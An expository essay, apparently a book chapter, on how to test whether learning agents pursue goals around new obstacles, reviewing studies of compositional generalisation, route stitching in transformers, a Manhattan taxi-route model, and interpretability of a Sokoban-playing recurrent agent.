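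Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found that accuracy rose with compound divergence instead of falling, which casts doubt on the measure. They trained small networks to turn instructions such as "look opposite left twice" into lists of actions. In one experiment, the verb "jump" appeared only on its own in training, but in longer instructions in the test. The networks almost always failed when training included no extra verbs, but succeeded most of the time when 90 invented verbs were added and the training set stayed roughly the same size.

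The invented verbs also increased the compound divergence, because training now contained many combinations that did not occur in the test. But the test was the same, and training prepared the networks better for it. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is "too vague" to be a general measure.

The same thing can happen with mazes. In the example with two walls and two exits, the compound divergence is 1 − s^0.1, where s is the share of training spent on the test pairings. If the agent practised them in 1,000 of 10,000 runs, the divergence is 0.21. If it then trains for another 990,000 runs in unrelated mazes, s falls to 0.001 and the divergence rises to 0.50, although the agent has still practised those pairings 1,000 times. A tester who uses this measure should therefore also report how many training runs contained the test pairings.

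To explain their result, Moisio and colleagues propose that many interchangeable verbs make it easier for a network to learn that "jump" is just another verb. The effect also held for phrases. In another experiment, phrases such as "a cat on a mat" appeared only as grammatical objects in training and as subjects in the test. Accuracy rose from 1.7% to 92.4% as the researchers added other kinds of noun phrase, but adding more sentences of the old kinds made no difference.

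An agent that has had to go round 90 kinds of obstacle in training may well treat the 91st as one more of them. Diverse training therefore makes a successful detour more likely, but it also makes it more plausible that the agent succeeded through a practised response to obstacles in general.

### Joining pieces of known routes

Some detours consist entirely of familiar pieces that the agent has never used together. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, call joining such pieces "stitching". Suppose a warehouse robot has records of two trips. One goes from the loading bay through a central crossing to the lift, and the other from the office through the same crossing to the exit. No recorded trip goes from the loading bay to the exit, but the robot can get there by following the first trip to the crossing and the second from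 there.

If the robot only imitates recorded trips to the requested destination, it has no example of leaving the loading bay for the exit. But it could also learn values by working backwards. It learns from the second trip that the crossing is close to the exit, and from the first that the loading bay leads to the crossing, so it also gives the loading bay a value for reaching the exit. All of this can happen during training and can produce a cached policy with the entry "at the loading bay, if the destination is the exit, go to the crossing".

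Taking an unseen route is therefore evidence against the robot having stored a copy of that route, but not against it using a cached policy. A new closure that the robot can't see from the start is a stricter test, because cached values it has not updated still lead it towards the blocked passage, as in the town with six places.

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied the joining problem in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They trained the networks on paths through a directed graph, which is a set of places linked by one-way connections. Each training example named a start and a target, then listed the places along a path between them. They then tested whether the networks could write out a valid path for a new pair of start and target.

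A simple algorithm solves this task with two tables. The first lists which places are directly connected, and the second which places can reach which targets. At each step, the algorithm moves to a connected place from which the target is reachable. Wang and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer could store both tables, so even a very small network has the capacity to solve the task.

They then analysed what training teaches a simplified version of that network. From place i, with target t, the probability that it moves to place k is proportional to

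exp(M(i, k) + V(t, k)),

where M and V are tables of learned weights. M can record that a connection from i to k exists, and V can record that k lies on a path to t. But training raises V(t, k) only if some training path to t actually moved to k. If paths to t occurred but none of them moved to k, training keeps pushing V(t, k) down, even if k can reach t in the real graph.

Suppose training contains three paths: P–Q–R, R–T–U and P–X–Y. The test is to find a path from P to U. The correct answer is P–Q–R–T–U, which joins the first path to the second. At P, the network has to choose between Q and X. In the only training path to U, the moves are to T and then to U, so training has lowered V(U, Q) and V(U, X) equally. The network therefore has no basis for choosing Q, even though only Q leads to U.

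Wang and colleagues found that transformers were generally accurate at finding paths, but significantly less accurate when the start and the target were connected only by joining segments from different training paths. Both kinds of test pair are new combinations of familiar values, but the two tables that the network learns are enough to explain success on pairs that require no joining. A tester should therefore separate the 1,500 new combinations into those that require joining and those that don't.

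The study explains why a network might fail at joining even when it is large enough to store everything it needs. Its theorem applies to a one-layer network whose attention is fixed on the target, so it does not show that every transformer will fail. The graph in the study also never changes, so no path is ever blocked.

Researchers also disagree about whether it is fair to expect a network to succeed on such tests. As Moisio and colleagues recount, Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a training set is fair if a lookup table that stores every step separately could solve the test from it. Moisio and colleagues find this too strict, because people understand sentences whose structure they have never met before. If a blocked-path test is fair in this sense, success can't rule out a system that looks up each step, because the lookup table would pass too. Success on an unfair test is better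 evidence, but failure is easier to excuse.

In *MemTransfer*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested new starts and blocked routes separately. They gave an agent 100 navigation tasks in a simulated warehouse, with records of expert trips as its memory. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, chose the agent's moves, and its weights stayed the same throughout. The researchers varied the form of the memory. One version supplied an entire recorded trip. Another found the recorded view most similar to the current one and supplied the expert's next six actions, much as a lookup baseline would, but the model still chose the moves. A third supplied a written summary of the warehouse and its routes.

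When the agent started where the recorded trip had started, it succeeded in 95.3% and 100% of tasks with the first two memories. From a new start, both figures fell by 48 to 49 percentage points. Success with the written summary changed much less, which suggests that knowing where things are is more useful from a new position than knowing what an expert did elsewhere.

Closing a passage produced a different ranking. The agent now had four recorded trips per task, and an alternative route was always available. With the summary, it kept only 39.3% of the success it had with the passage open. With the two memories of recorded trips, it kept 56% to 58%, possibly because four trips from different starts contained parts of the alternative route. Without any record of past trips, it kept 44.8%, so the closure made the tasks harder even when there was no outdated memory to mislead the agent. These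 percentages are relative to each version's own earlier success, so they don't show which version completed the most tasks. Still, they show that a system can cope well with one new factor and badly with another, so testers have to test closures directly.

Tang and colleagues also counted how often the agent tried to enter a newly blocked cell, and how often it still completed the task after trying. These counts are worth copying because an agent that reaches the goal without ever approaching the blocked cell might have taken the other route anyway.

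### New to the developers as well

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues for a stricter standard, under which a task should be new to a system's developers as well as to the system, because developers can supply a response that the training data lacks. For example, a programmer could give an agent trained only in open mazes the instruction "if the first corridor is closed, take the second." The agent would then make a flawless detour on its first attempt, even though its training record contained no closures.

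This is a real gap in a test that considers only the training data, but Chollet was trying to measure intelligence, which is different from goal pursuit. A satellite navigation system plans a new route round a closed road because programmers who expected roads to close wrote the search procedure, so the task is not new to them. The detour is little evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, but it still results from planning towards a destination. The developers' foresight weakens the evidence of a goal only if they supplied a specific response to the obstacle, as in the instruction about the second corridor.

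A tester can't prove that no developer ever thought of a closed corridor, but can choose the test layouts after the system is finished, keep them private, and ask the developers what they built in by hand. Chollet's ARC benchmarks include private tasks for the same reason. Developers can also adapt a system to a test without training on it. Keysers and colleagues warn that choosing a network's settings by its scores on examples similar to the test leaks information about the test, and they recommend using a random split instead.

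### Who chooses the factors

One objection to this approach is that a task can be described in many ways, and what counts as new depends on the description. Suppose training included walls at positions 1 to 5 in a corridor, with detours of 8 to 12 steps. The test puts a wall at position 9, where the detour takes 10 steps. The test falls outside the training range if we describe tasks by wall position, but inside it if we describe them by detour length. A determined analyst could probably find a description that makes almost any obstacle familiar, and another that makes it new.

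Language researchers have the same problem. Moisio and colleagues measure diversity by counting the ways in which a grammar can build each type of phrase, and they acknowledge that the count depends on the grammar. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* makes the similar point that no system can generalise to all test environments, so choosing which ones to consider reflects an assumption about what might occur.

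The objection is correct that no description is neutral, but this is a smaller problem than it might seem, because the tester is trying to rule out particular rival explanations and each one already implies a description. The relevant factor is position if the explanation is that the agent learned what to do at each wall position, and length if it is that the agent can follow any detour of up to 12 steps. The test above is new relative to the first explanation but not the second. If both are plausible, the tester should find an obstacle that is new under both descriptions, such as a wall at position 9 that requires a detour of 20 steps.

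An artificial description, such as one that counts walls differently at even and odd positions, matters only if someone can explain how the system would come to respond to it.

The tester should also write down the factors before seeing any results. Otherwise, the tester could easily call the obstacle new after a success and too hard after a failure. Writing them down first guards against this bias but does not show that the factors are the right ones.

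The tester has to check whether the system responds to each factor, most simply by changing one factor at a time in familiar mazes. If moving the goal never changes the agent's route, the goal marker probably doesn't influence its behaviour, so a familiar wall combined with a new goal position presents nothing new to it. If changing the floor pattern does change the route, the pattern belongs on the list of factors even though it has nothing to do with the maze. The tester should keep the agent's weights fixed and clear its memory after each run so that it doesn't learn from these checks.

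The checks can miss a factor that a system ignores within the familiar range but responds to outside it. An agent might treat corridors of 5 to 15 cells alike and then fail in a corridor of 40 cells because its memory of the run is too short. If it fails to make a detour in such a corridor, the tester should run it in an open corridor of the same length before attributing the failure to the wall.

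## Checking what the training data covered: taxi routes in Manhattan

A tester who knows how the training data was made can often work out which obstacles it covered. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers to give taxi directions in Manhattan. They generated the training routes in three ways, then tested how each model performed when they forced it off its route.

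The Manhattan map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each street leaves its intersection in one of eight compass directions. The models learned from written routes, without access to the map. Each route contains an origin, a destination, a list of turns such as "north, east, east" and an end marker. The models learned to predict each item from the ones before it. In the test, a model received a new origin and destination and wrote out the turns. A route counts as valid if every turn follows a real street and it ends at the destination.

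No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data, so a model could not pass the test by reproducing a memorized route for that exact trip. It could still reproduce the end of a longer memorized route, because a training route may have passed through the test origin on its way to the same destination.

The three methods produced very different routes:

- **Shortest paths** follow the shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi trips.
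- **Noisy shortest paths** do the same after the researchers lengthen the streets at random, as if there were traffic. They used 50 versions of this traffic.
- **Random walks** start at a random intersection and take random exits for 3 to 100 turns. The place where the walk happens to stop becomes its "destination".

| Training set | Routes | Tokens (items in the routes) | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
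| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.12 billion | 89 million parameters |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters |

### One forced turn

During the test, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination within the limit of 100 turns. This is more like a wrong turn than a closed road, because the street stays open and the model's input includes a turn it did not generate but no indication that anything is blocked.

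The table gives the share of valid routes when the researchers forced different percentages of turns. The standard errors, up to 0.05, suggest that each figure comes from about 100 routes.

| Training set | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

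The drop from 0.99 to 0.69 means that a single forced turn was usually enough to ruin a route. Routes in the shortest-path set average about 38 turns, so forcing 1% of turns affects only about 1 − 0.99³⁸ = 32% of routes, yet the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 0.692 over 1,000 trials, for a model of the same shape after 30 passes through the shortest-path data, so longer training doesn't seem to help.

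The model was trained on shortest-path routes, none of which showed how to continue after a wrong turn. As soon as the researchers forced a wrong turn, the list of turns so far was unlike anything in the training data.

After a forced turn, though, the taxi was often somewhere familiar. There are about 21 million possible pairs of current intersection and destination, and the shortest-path routes contain about 111 million turns, so many of these pairs must have occurred in training on trips from other origins. A rule that used only the current intersection and the destination could have handled many forced turns. The model's failures are good evidence that it had not learned such a rule, or could not apply it after an unfamiliar series of turns.

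The forced turn was ordinary for the random-walk model. The researchers picked it at random from the legal exits, just as they had picked every turn in the model's training data, and the training walks constantly moved away from their eventual endpoints. A model that merely continued routes as its training walks did would also recover from a forced turn, so success doesn't count against that rival explanation.

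Vafa and colleagues also tried a harsher version, forcing the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93% of the time when they forced half the turns, and 51% when they forced three quarters.

They found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. When they replaced 10% of each model's moves with random legal ones, the model trained on championship games completed only 5% of its games without an illegal move, while the one trained on synthetic games completed 97%. Championship players presumably avoid many of these random moves.

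### Size, quantity or kind of route

Comparing the first and last rows of the table does not isolate the effect of the kind of route, because the random-walk model was also about 17 times as large as the shortest-path model and trained on about 31 times as many routes. A larger model with more data might recover from wrong turns better whichever kind of route it was trained on.

The noisy-shortest-path model is a useful control because it has 1.5 billion parameters, like the random-walk model, and processed more tokens in training. It processed about 8.4 billion tokens in five passes through its data, while the random-walk model processed 4.7 billion in one pass. It still recovered no better than the small shortest-path model, so neither size nor the total amount of training can explain the difference. But it trained on only a third as many distinct routes as the random-walk model, so the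 number of routes may have mattered.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, control for model size by training a much smaller transformer on the random walks, with six passes through the data. Its 48 layers of width 384 have the same number of weights as the shortest-path model's 12 layers of width 768, excluding the weights that encode the inputs. When 75% of turns were forced at random, 85% of its routes were valid, while the shortest-path model produced no valid routes.

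The number of routes is harder to rule out as an explanation, but a training run in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) comes close. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas trained a small model of the same shape on random walks and tested it at intervals. After 10,000 updates, it had processed about 0.66 billion tokens, the equivalent of 12 or 13 million walks, and it reached its destination in 29% of detour tests. The noisy-shortest-path model reached its destination in 0.2% of their detour tests, although it was trained on more than twice as many distinct routes and had nearly 13 times as much training. This is fairly strong evidence that the kind of route matters in its own right.

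Each model's test trips resembled its own training routes. Half of the random walks ended within about nine moves of where they began, so the random-walk model usually had a shorter way to go. This difference can't explain why one forced turn ruined most shortest-path routes, but it makes the figures for 75% hard to compare between models.

### A map, a position and a compass

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map had streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets, and they concluded that the models had not recovered the street map. This seemed to explain the models' failures under frequent forced turns.

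Beckmann and colleagues examined the internal activations of the 1.5-billion-parameter random-walk model and came to a different conclusion about the map. They averaged the activations over many visits to an intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents that intersection. To read the taxi's position during a new ride, they checked which direction best matched the current activations. At the best layer, this method identified the position correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

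The model might not use the position that could be read from it, so they also edited that position. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted the direction for that intersection and added the direction for another, where a different turn would lead to the destination. In 93% of 200 such cases, the model chose the turn that was right for the false position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they used random intersections instead.

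The model also encodes the streets, and the results suggest that its map is good but imperfect. Using only the direction for an intersection, the researchers recovered its exact set of legal exits in 99.4% of cases. When they supplied an intersection and a turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

The model tracks its position using its representations of the places it recently passed, instead of recomputing everything from the full list of turns. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the researchers could normally read the current intersection 99.8% of the time. When they erased the position information from all earlier steps, this fell to 14.8%. Keeping only the most recent earlier position raised it to 60%, and keeping the last six raised it to 91.7%.

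The model has a separate representation of the destination's direction, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. It could learn this from walks that had no goal because the direction still helps to predict the turns. Each route states its destination at the start, and if a walk ended two blocks to the north, its next turn was more likely to be north than south.

The compass affects where the taxi goes. When the researchers set it to a chosen bearing, the taxi's course over the next 12 moves differed from that bearing by a median of 18 degrees. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves remained legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing an unrelated part of the representation of the same size left that share at 94%.

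### How positions interfere

If the model has a map, a position and a compass, something else must explain its illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to how it stores positions. The activations at each layer have 1,600 dimensions, but the directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 of them. That is far too few for every direction to be at right angles to all the others. On average, the angle between an intersection's direction and the closest other direction is only 48 degrees.

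Overlap of this kind makes weak signals risky. Suppose the taxi is at intersection A, and the directions for A and intersection B are 48 degrees apart. A signal of strength 100 for A also registers as about 67 for B, because the cosine of 48 degrees is 0.67. Noise must add more than 33 to B's reading before B appears to be the current position. If the signal for A weakens to 50, noise of 17 is enough. When B appears to be the current position, the model favours turns that are legal there, some of which may not exist at A.

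This often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal exits tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at B is usually legal at A. The positions from earlier steps can then bring the estimate back to A within a few moves. An illegal turn becomes likely when the signal is so weak, or the noise so strong, that an intersection with different exits has a stronger signal than the correct one. In some cases the correct intersection still has the strongest signal, but several wrong ones together push the model towards an illegal turn.

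A comparison by Beckmann and colleagues gives no sign that a single forced turn is especially likely to cause such errors. The signal for the correct position changed by about as much after forced turns as after turns the model chose, and so did the noise. The model had evidently registered the forced turns, since the signal was for the place the taxi had actually reached. This fits the training data, in which every turn was random. The comparison is simple, though, because the researchers did not match the two groups of turns for their place in the ride.

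### Late in the ride and still far away

Errors were most common when the taxi had been driving for a long time and was still far from its destination, which Beckmann and colleagues defined as at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 still to go. Such situations made up only 0.1% of those in held-out random walks.

After 60 turns, a walk was rarely as far as 20 moves from where it would stop. No walk lasted more than 100 turns, so it had at most 40 left, and a walk that chooses exits at random rarely gets 20 moves away in 40 turns.

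In their stress test, the researchers gave the model trips between intersections typically 32 moves apart and did not force any turns. Now 5.4% of situations were late and far away, and these accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns. The model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of trips and reached its destination on 81%, which agrees with Vafa and colleagues' report that about 20% of this model's routes were invalid when they drew origins and destinations at random. Longer trips thus caused many failures without any obstacle, although the model also chose its turns with some randomness in these tests instead of always taking the most likely one.

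Another experiment isolates the effect of distance more cleanly. The researchers took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination within each pair. The model went on to make 0.06 illegal turns per thousand moves when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away, and 9.18 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. The researchers could read the correct position at the end of both routes in 419 of 420 cases, so the problem began later in the ride.

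Frequent forced turns also leave the taxi far from its destination late in the trip. In their detour test, Beckmann and colleagues overrode the model 75% of the time with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, as long as the destination remained within reach. Such turns usually point away from the destination. By move 60, the taxi was typically about 30 moves away, and the requirement to keep the destination within reach started to bring it back only then. With a looser threshold of 40 moves taken and 20 to go, 32.3% of situations in the detour test were late and far away, compared with 15.0% in the stress test and 0.4% in held-out random walks.

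Of 10,000 rides in the detour test, 63.6% stopped at the destination, 25.6% ended with an illegal turn and 10.7% stopped somewhere else. The 74% in Vafa and colleagues' results comes from random turns, so it is not the right comparison for this test. The table lists results for random-walk models when the researchers forced 75% of turns.

| Model | Forced turn | Tested by | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
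| Large, one pass through the data | Random | Vafa and colleagues | 74% |
| Large, one pass | Least likely | Vafa and colleagues | 51% |
| Large, one pass | Least likely | Beckmann and colleagues | 63.6% |
| Small, six passes | Random | Teoh and colleagues | 85% |
| Small, six passes | Least likely | Beckmann and colleagues | 77.5% |

As expected, the least likely turns are harder than random ones for both models. The gap between 51% and 63.6% is more puzzling, because the model and the type of forced turn are the same. The gap is about two and a half times the lower figure's standard error of 5 percentage points. That is rather large for chance, and a difference in settings may be part of the reason. Either way, the larger sample gives the more precise estimate.

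### Repairing the position signal

If a weak position signal causes the illegal turns, strengthening it should prevent some of them. Just before an illegal turn, Beckmann and colleagues either restored the signal for the correct intersection or removed the noise around it. Both edits made illegal turns less likely for every type of position error they had identified. Random edits of the same size reduced the probability of an illegal turn by at most 9%.

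They also reinforced the correct position after every move of a ride. In the stress test, this reduced the share of rides with an illegal turn from 8.5% to 2.7%. In 1,000 detour tests, it raised the success rate from 63.1% to 71.9%.

These results support the claim that the model has a usable map and sometimes loses track of its position on it. But the repair removed only about a quarter of the failures in the detour test, even though it in effect gave the model its position after every move. A stronger or better placed edit might do more. Some of the remaining failures may have other causes, such as a signal that builds up late in long rides and makes the model more likely to stop before the taxi has arrived.

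### What the scores hide

Vafa and colleagues varied how often they forced the taxi to turn. For the random-walk model, forcing more turns also kept the taxi away from its destination until late in the ride. The model was familiar with the turns themselves, but being away from the destination that late was rare in its training, so its results may reflect more than how well it copes with forced turns. An obstacle can therefore differ from training in one respect while the system struggles because of another.

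A search of the training data might not have revealed this. Late stages of rides and distant destinations both occurred in training, and so did the combination, though rarely. If 0.1% of the situations in the 4.7 billion training tokens were late and far away, there were several million of them. A tester who checked only whether such cases occurred would have called the condition familiar. Their tiny share of the training data may have mattered more than their number, though nobody has tested this by adding more of them.

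All the random-walk model's routes were valid when 10% of turns were forced, but this may not show that it was pursuing a destination. It had practised such turns throughout training, and many of its destinations were close. After Beckmann and colleagues removed the goal compass, the taxi still passed through 54% of destinations 7 to 11 moves away by following legal streets for up to 128 moves. Arriving at a nearby destination is therefore weak evidence that the model was heading for it. The experiments in which changing the compass changed the taxi's course are much better evidence, and they involved no forced turns.

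Beckmann and colleagues found a goal compass in the shortest-path model too, so its failure after a single wrong turn does not show that it had only memorised routes and had no representation of where it was going. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi's course had a typical error of 25.8 degrees, compared with 18.1 degrees for the large random-walk model and about 90 degrees for a random course. The shortest-path model's representations of intersections were much poorer, and few of them reliably changed its next turn when the researchers edited them.

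The small model they tested during training shows the same separation over time. After 1,500 updates, the taxi already followed the bearing they set on the compass with a typical error of 24.6 degrees, but the model passed only 4% of detour tests. By the end of training, the error had fallen only to 18.3 degrees, while the success rate had risen to 77%. Meanwhile, the share of intersections the researchers could read reliably rose from 8.8% to 99.6%. So for most of training, a failed detour was stronger evidence that the model tracked its position poorly than that it didn't represent a destination.

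A tester can check whether the obstacle caused a failure by comparing forced and unforced rides at the same stage and the same distance from the destination. A tester can also check the obstacle's role when an agent fails in an unusually long corridor.

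## Looking inside the agent: walls added during a Sokoban puzzle

Bush and colleagues blocked a route by adding a wall while an agent was solving a Sokoban puzzle, whereas the forced turns in the taxi experiments left every street open. They read the agent's planned route from its activations before and after adding the wall.

In this Sokoban puzzle, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes four boxes onto four marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable many moves before this becomes obvious.

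*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of agent, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It learns from rewards, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. The version discussed here has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them using filters that cover small neighbourhoods of squares. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It carries the stored numbers over from one move to the next, so it can keep a plan in memory.

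The agent solved 99% of test levels it had not trained on, and it solved more when Guez and colleagues gave it extra time to compute before its first move. They chose to judge planning by behaviour alone, which leaves open whether the agent searched for routes or had learned a very good rule for turning layouts into moves.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on 8×8 boards and used linear probes to read its plans. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way. Each probe's possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

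Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. It still did far better than a probe that received the raw board, so the network must have already done most of the computation needed to predict the moves. When the researchers drew the box predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the agent used these plans, they also edited the activations. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the direction for the first move along the long route at the start of that route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, alongside the rates for edits of similar size from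 untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the untrained probes, but the gap is clear, especially for boxes in the third layer. This was in effect a blocked-path test in which the researchers closed the route in the agent's plan but left it open on the board. However, the edit also pointed the agent towards the long route, which gave it some help with the detour.

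These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested another DRC network on standard difficult levels. When they edited the planned direction of a box, the agent's action changed to match in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have got a box stuck. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

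### Adding a wall and taking one away

For the blocked-route test, Bush and colleagues let the agent make one move and then added a wall across the route it had planned for one of the boxes. Over the next few moves, the decoded plan changed to a different route to the same target. In one level, the plan changed from pushing the central box straight down to pushing it right, down, left and then up.

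The examples establish that the agent can replan around a new wall, but not how often it does so, because the paper shows just five such levels, all handmade and chosen as illustrations. It shows the decoded plans for only the first six moves, not whether the agent went on to solve the levels.

In the reverse test, they removed a wall to open a shorter route. The table lists their five examples.

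| Wall removed after | Planned route for the box | Shorter route | Plan changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | Up, right, down | Right | Yes |
| Move 3 | Right, up, left, down | Left, up | No |
| Move 2 | Left, up, right | Right, up | Yes |
| Move 2 | Up and around a wall | Through the gap | No |
| Move 1 | Around a wall | Down | Yes |

Across the two tests, the two failures are more informative than the eight successes. The network receives the whole board as input before every move, so a good rule for mapping layouts to routes would find the better route whether a wall had appeared or disappeared. The failures suggest that the agent carries its old plan forward and does not always search for a better one.

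This makes sense given the scoring. In the version of the game that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.1 points per move and earns 10 for finishing a level. If a new gap opens a route six moves shorter and the agent keeps its old one, it loses 0.6 points, but if it keeps a route that a new wall has blocked, it may not finish the level. The failures are therefore poor evidence that the agent lacks a goal, though they count against the idea that it constantly re-evaluates its options.

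Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops searching for alternatives. The timing fits this, since the plan changed in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first move, but in only one of the three where it disappeared later. But five examples are too few to rely on. Each plan also comes from a single layer, so the other layers may have held a different plan.

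### Longer corridors need more time

A third experiment measured success rates. Each level had a corridor with one entrance and a box and a target at the far end. A second target lay in the entrance, with a second box beside it and the agent next to that box. The agent had to push the nearby box out of the way, because the obvious first move, pushing it onto the nearby target, would seal the corridor and make the level unsolvable.

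Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for zero to five moves before acting, which gave it three extra ticks of computation per move. They had 80 levels for each corridor length. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no waiting moves for corridors of length 2, two for length 10 and three for length 14. It needed one for the remaining length, which is 6 in their description of the levels and 4 in their results. This is probably a slip, and the pattern is the same either way. (The number of levels is also slightly odd, because eight designs, each reflected and rotated into eight versions, would make 64.)

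The decoded plans suggest that waiting helped because it gave the agent more time to plan. In five examples with the longest corridor, the agent at first planned to make the fatal push. As it waited, a planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the nearby box aside. Long corridors may have been rarer in training, but that can't explain why waiting helped, since standing still for a few moves doesn't make a board more familiar.

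Anyone running a blocked-path test should therefore give the system time to compute before counting a failure against it. Without that time, this agent would seem to aim only to put the nearest box on the nearest target, but in many levels three more moves of computation would reverse that conclusion.

An agent may also get this time through its own moves. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. When they forced it to wait six moves first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. So pacing in front of an obstacle, which can look like confusion, was mostly a way for this agent to get more computing time.

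### How the network extends a path and gives it up

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went back to the same network and worked out much of its planning mechanism from the weights. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and each channel holds one number per square. They classed 59 of these as path channels, which store planned moves. For example, a high value on a square in a "box down" channel means the agent plans to push a box down from there. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

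The network builds a route in several steps:

1. The first filters, which read the board, start short pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets.
2. Other filters, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen each piece by a square at a time. Some continue in a straight line and weaker ones make turns. The pieces grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet.
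3. Where a path runs into a wall, the values become negative. The same kernels carry the negative values back along the path and erase it.
4. If several directions remain possible on one square, each suppresses the others until the strongest wins.

In one 20×20 level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction. It continued straight ahead, because the straight kernels are stronger, then turned at one wall and ran into another. Negative values spread back along this branch towards the junction, the other branch replaced it, and the path joined the one growing from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the blocked branch and drew its route through the wall.

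Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this on moments from 512 levels when a planned move suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for imminent moves. They point out that negative values in the imminent-move channels also have other uses, such as suppressing competing directions.

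They then tested how much the agent relies on the plan it carries over from earlier moves. In a chosen group of channels, they replaced the stored values with what the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3%. So on these medium-difficulty levels, the agent relied on its earlier plan rather than working out its route afresh before each move.

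The mechanism may also explain the ignored gaps. The researchers filled in most of two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and left two squares missing from each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. So the network normally takes the shorter route without comparing lengths. It completes that route sooner, and by the time it completes the longer one, the shorter one is already suppressing it.

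If Bush and colleagues' agent works in the same way, a finished route starts with a large advantage over a route through a new gap. Two of the three new routes the agent adopted were straight lines, which the stronger kernels would favour. This is only a plausible guess, because Bush and colleagues' agent was a separate network with a different input format and less training. But Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks of their own, so the mechanism doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run.

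### From 10×10 boards to 40×40

The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, counting the border of walls. Its final stage works only at that size, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with simple probes that read the next move from the last layer. The rest of the network, unchanged, could then solve some much larger levels. But it failed on simple zigzag corridors on boards larger than 15×15, no matter how long it computed.

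According to the later analysis, this happens because a path's activations fade as it grows, and after 10 to 15 squares the network can't extend it any further. The same limit appears in the level with the junction, which the network solved at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the stored numbers by a constant, the paths grew longer and the network solved the 40×40 version as well. They give the constant as 1.4 in the main text, but in an appendix they report that 1.2 was enough and show a 40×40 board on which 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop. The lower figure seems more reliable, because the appendix describes both settings.

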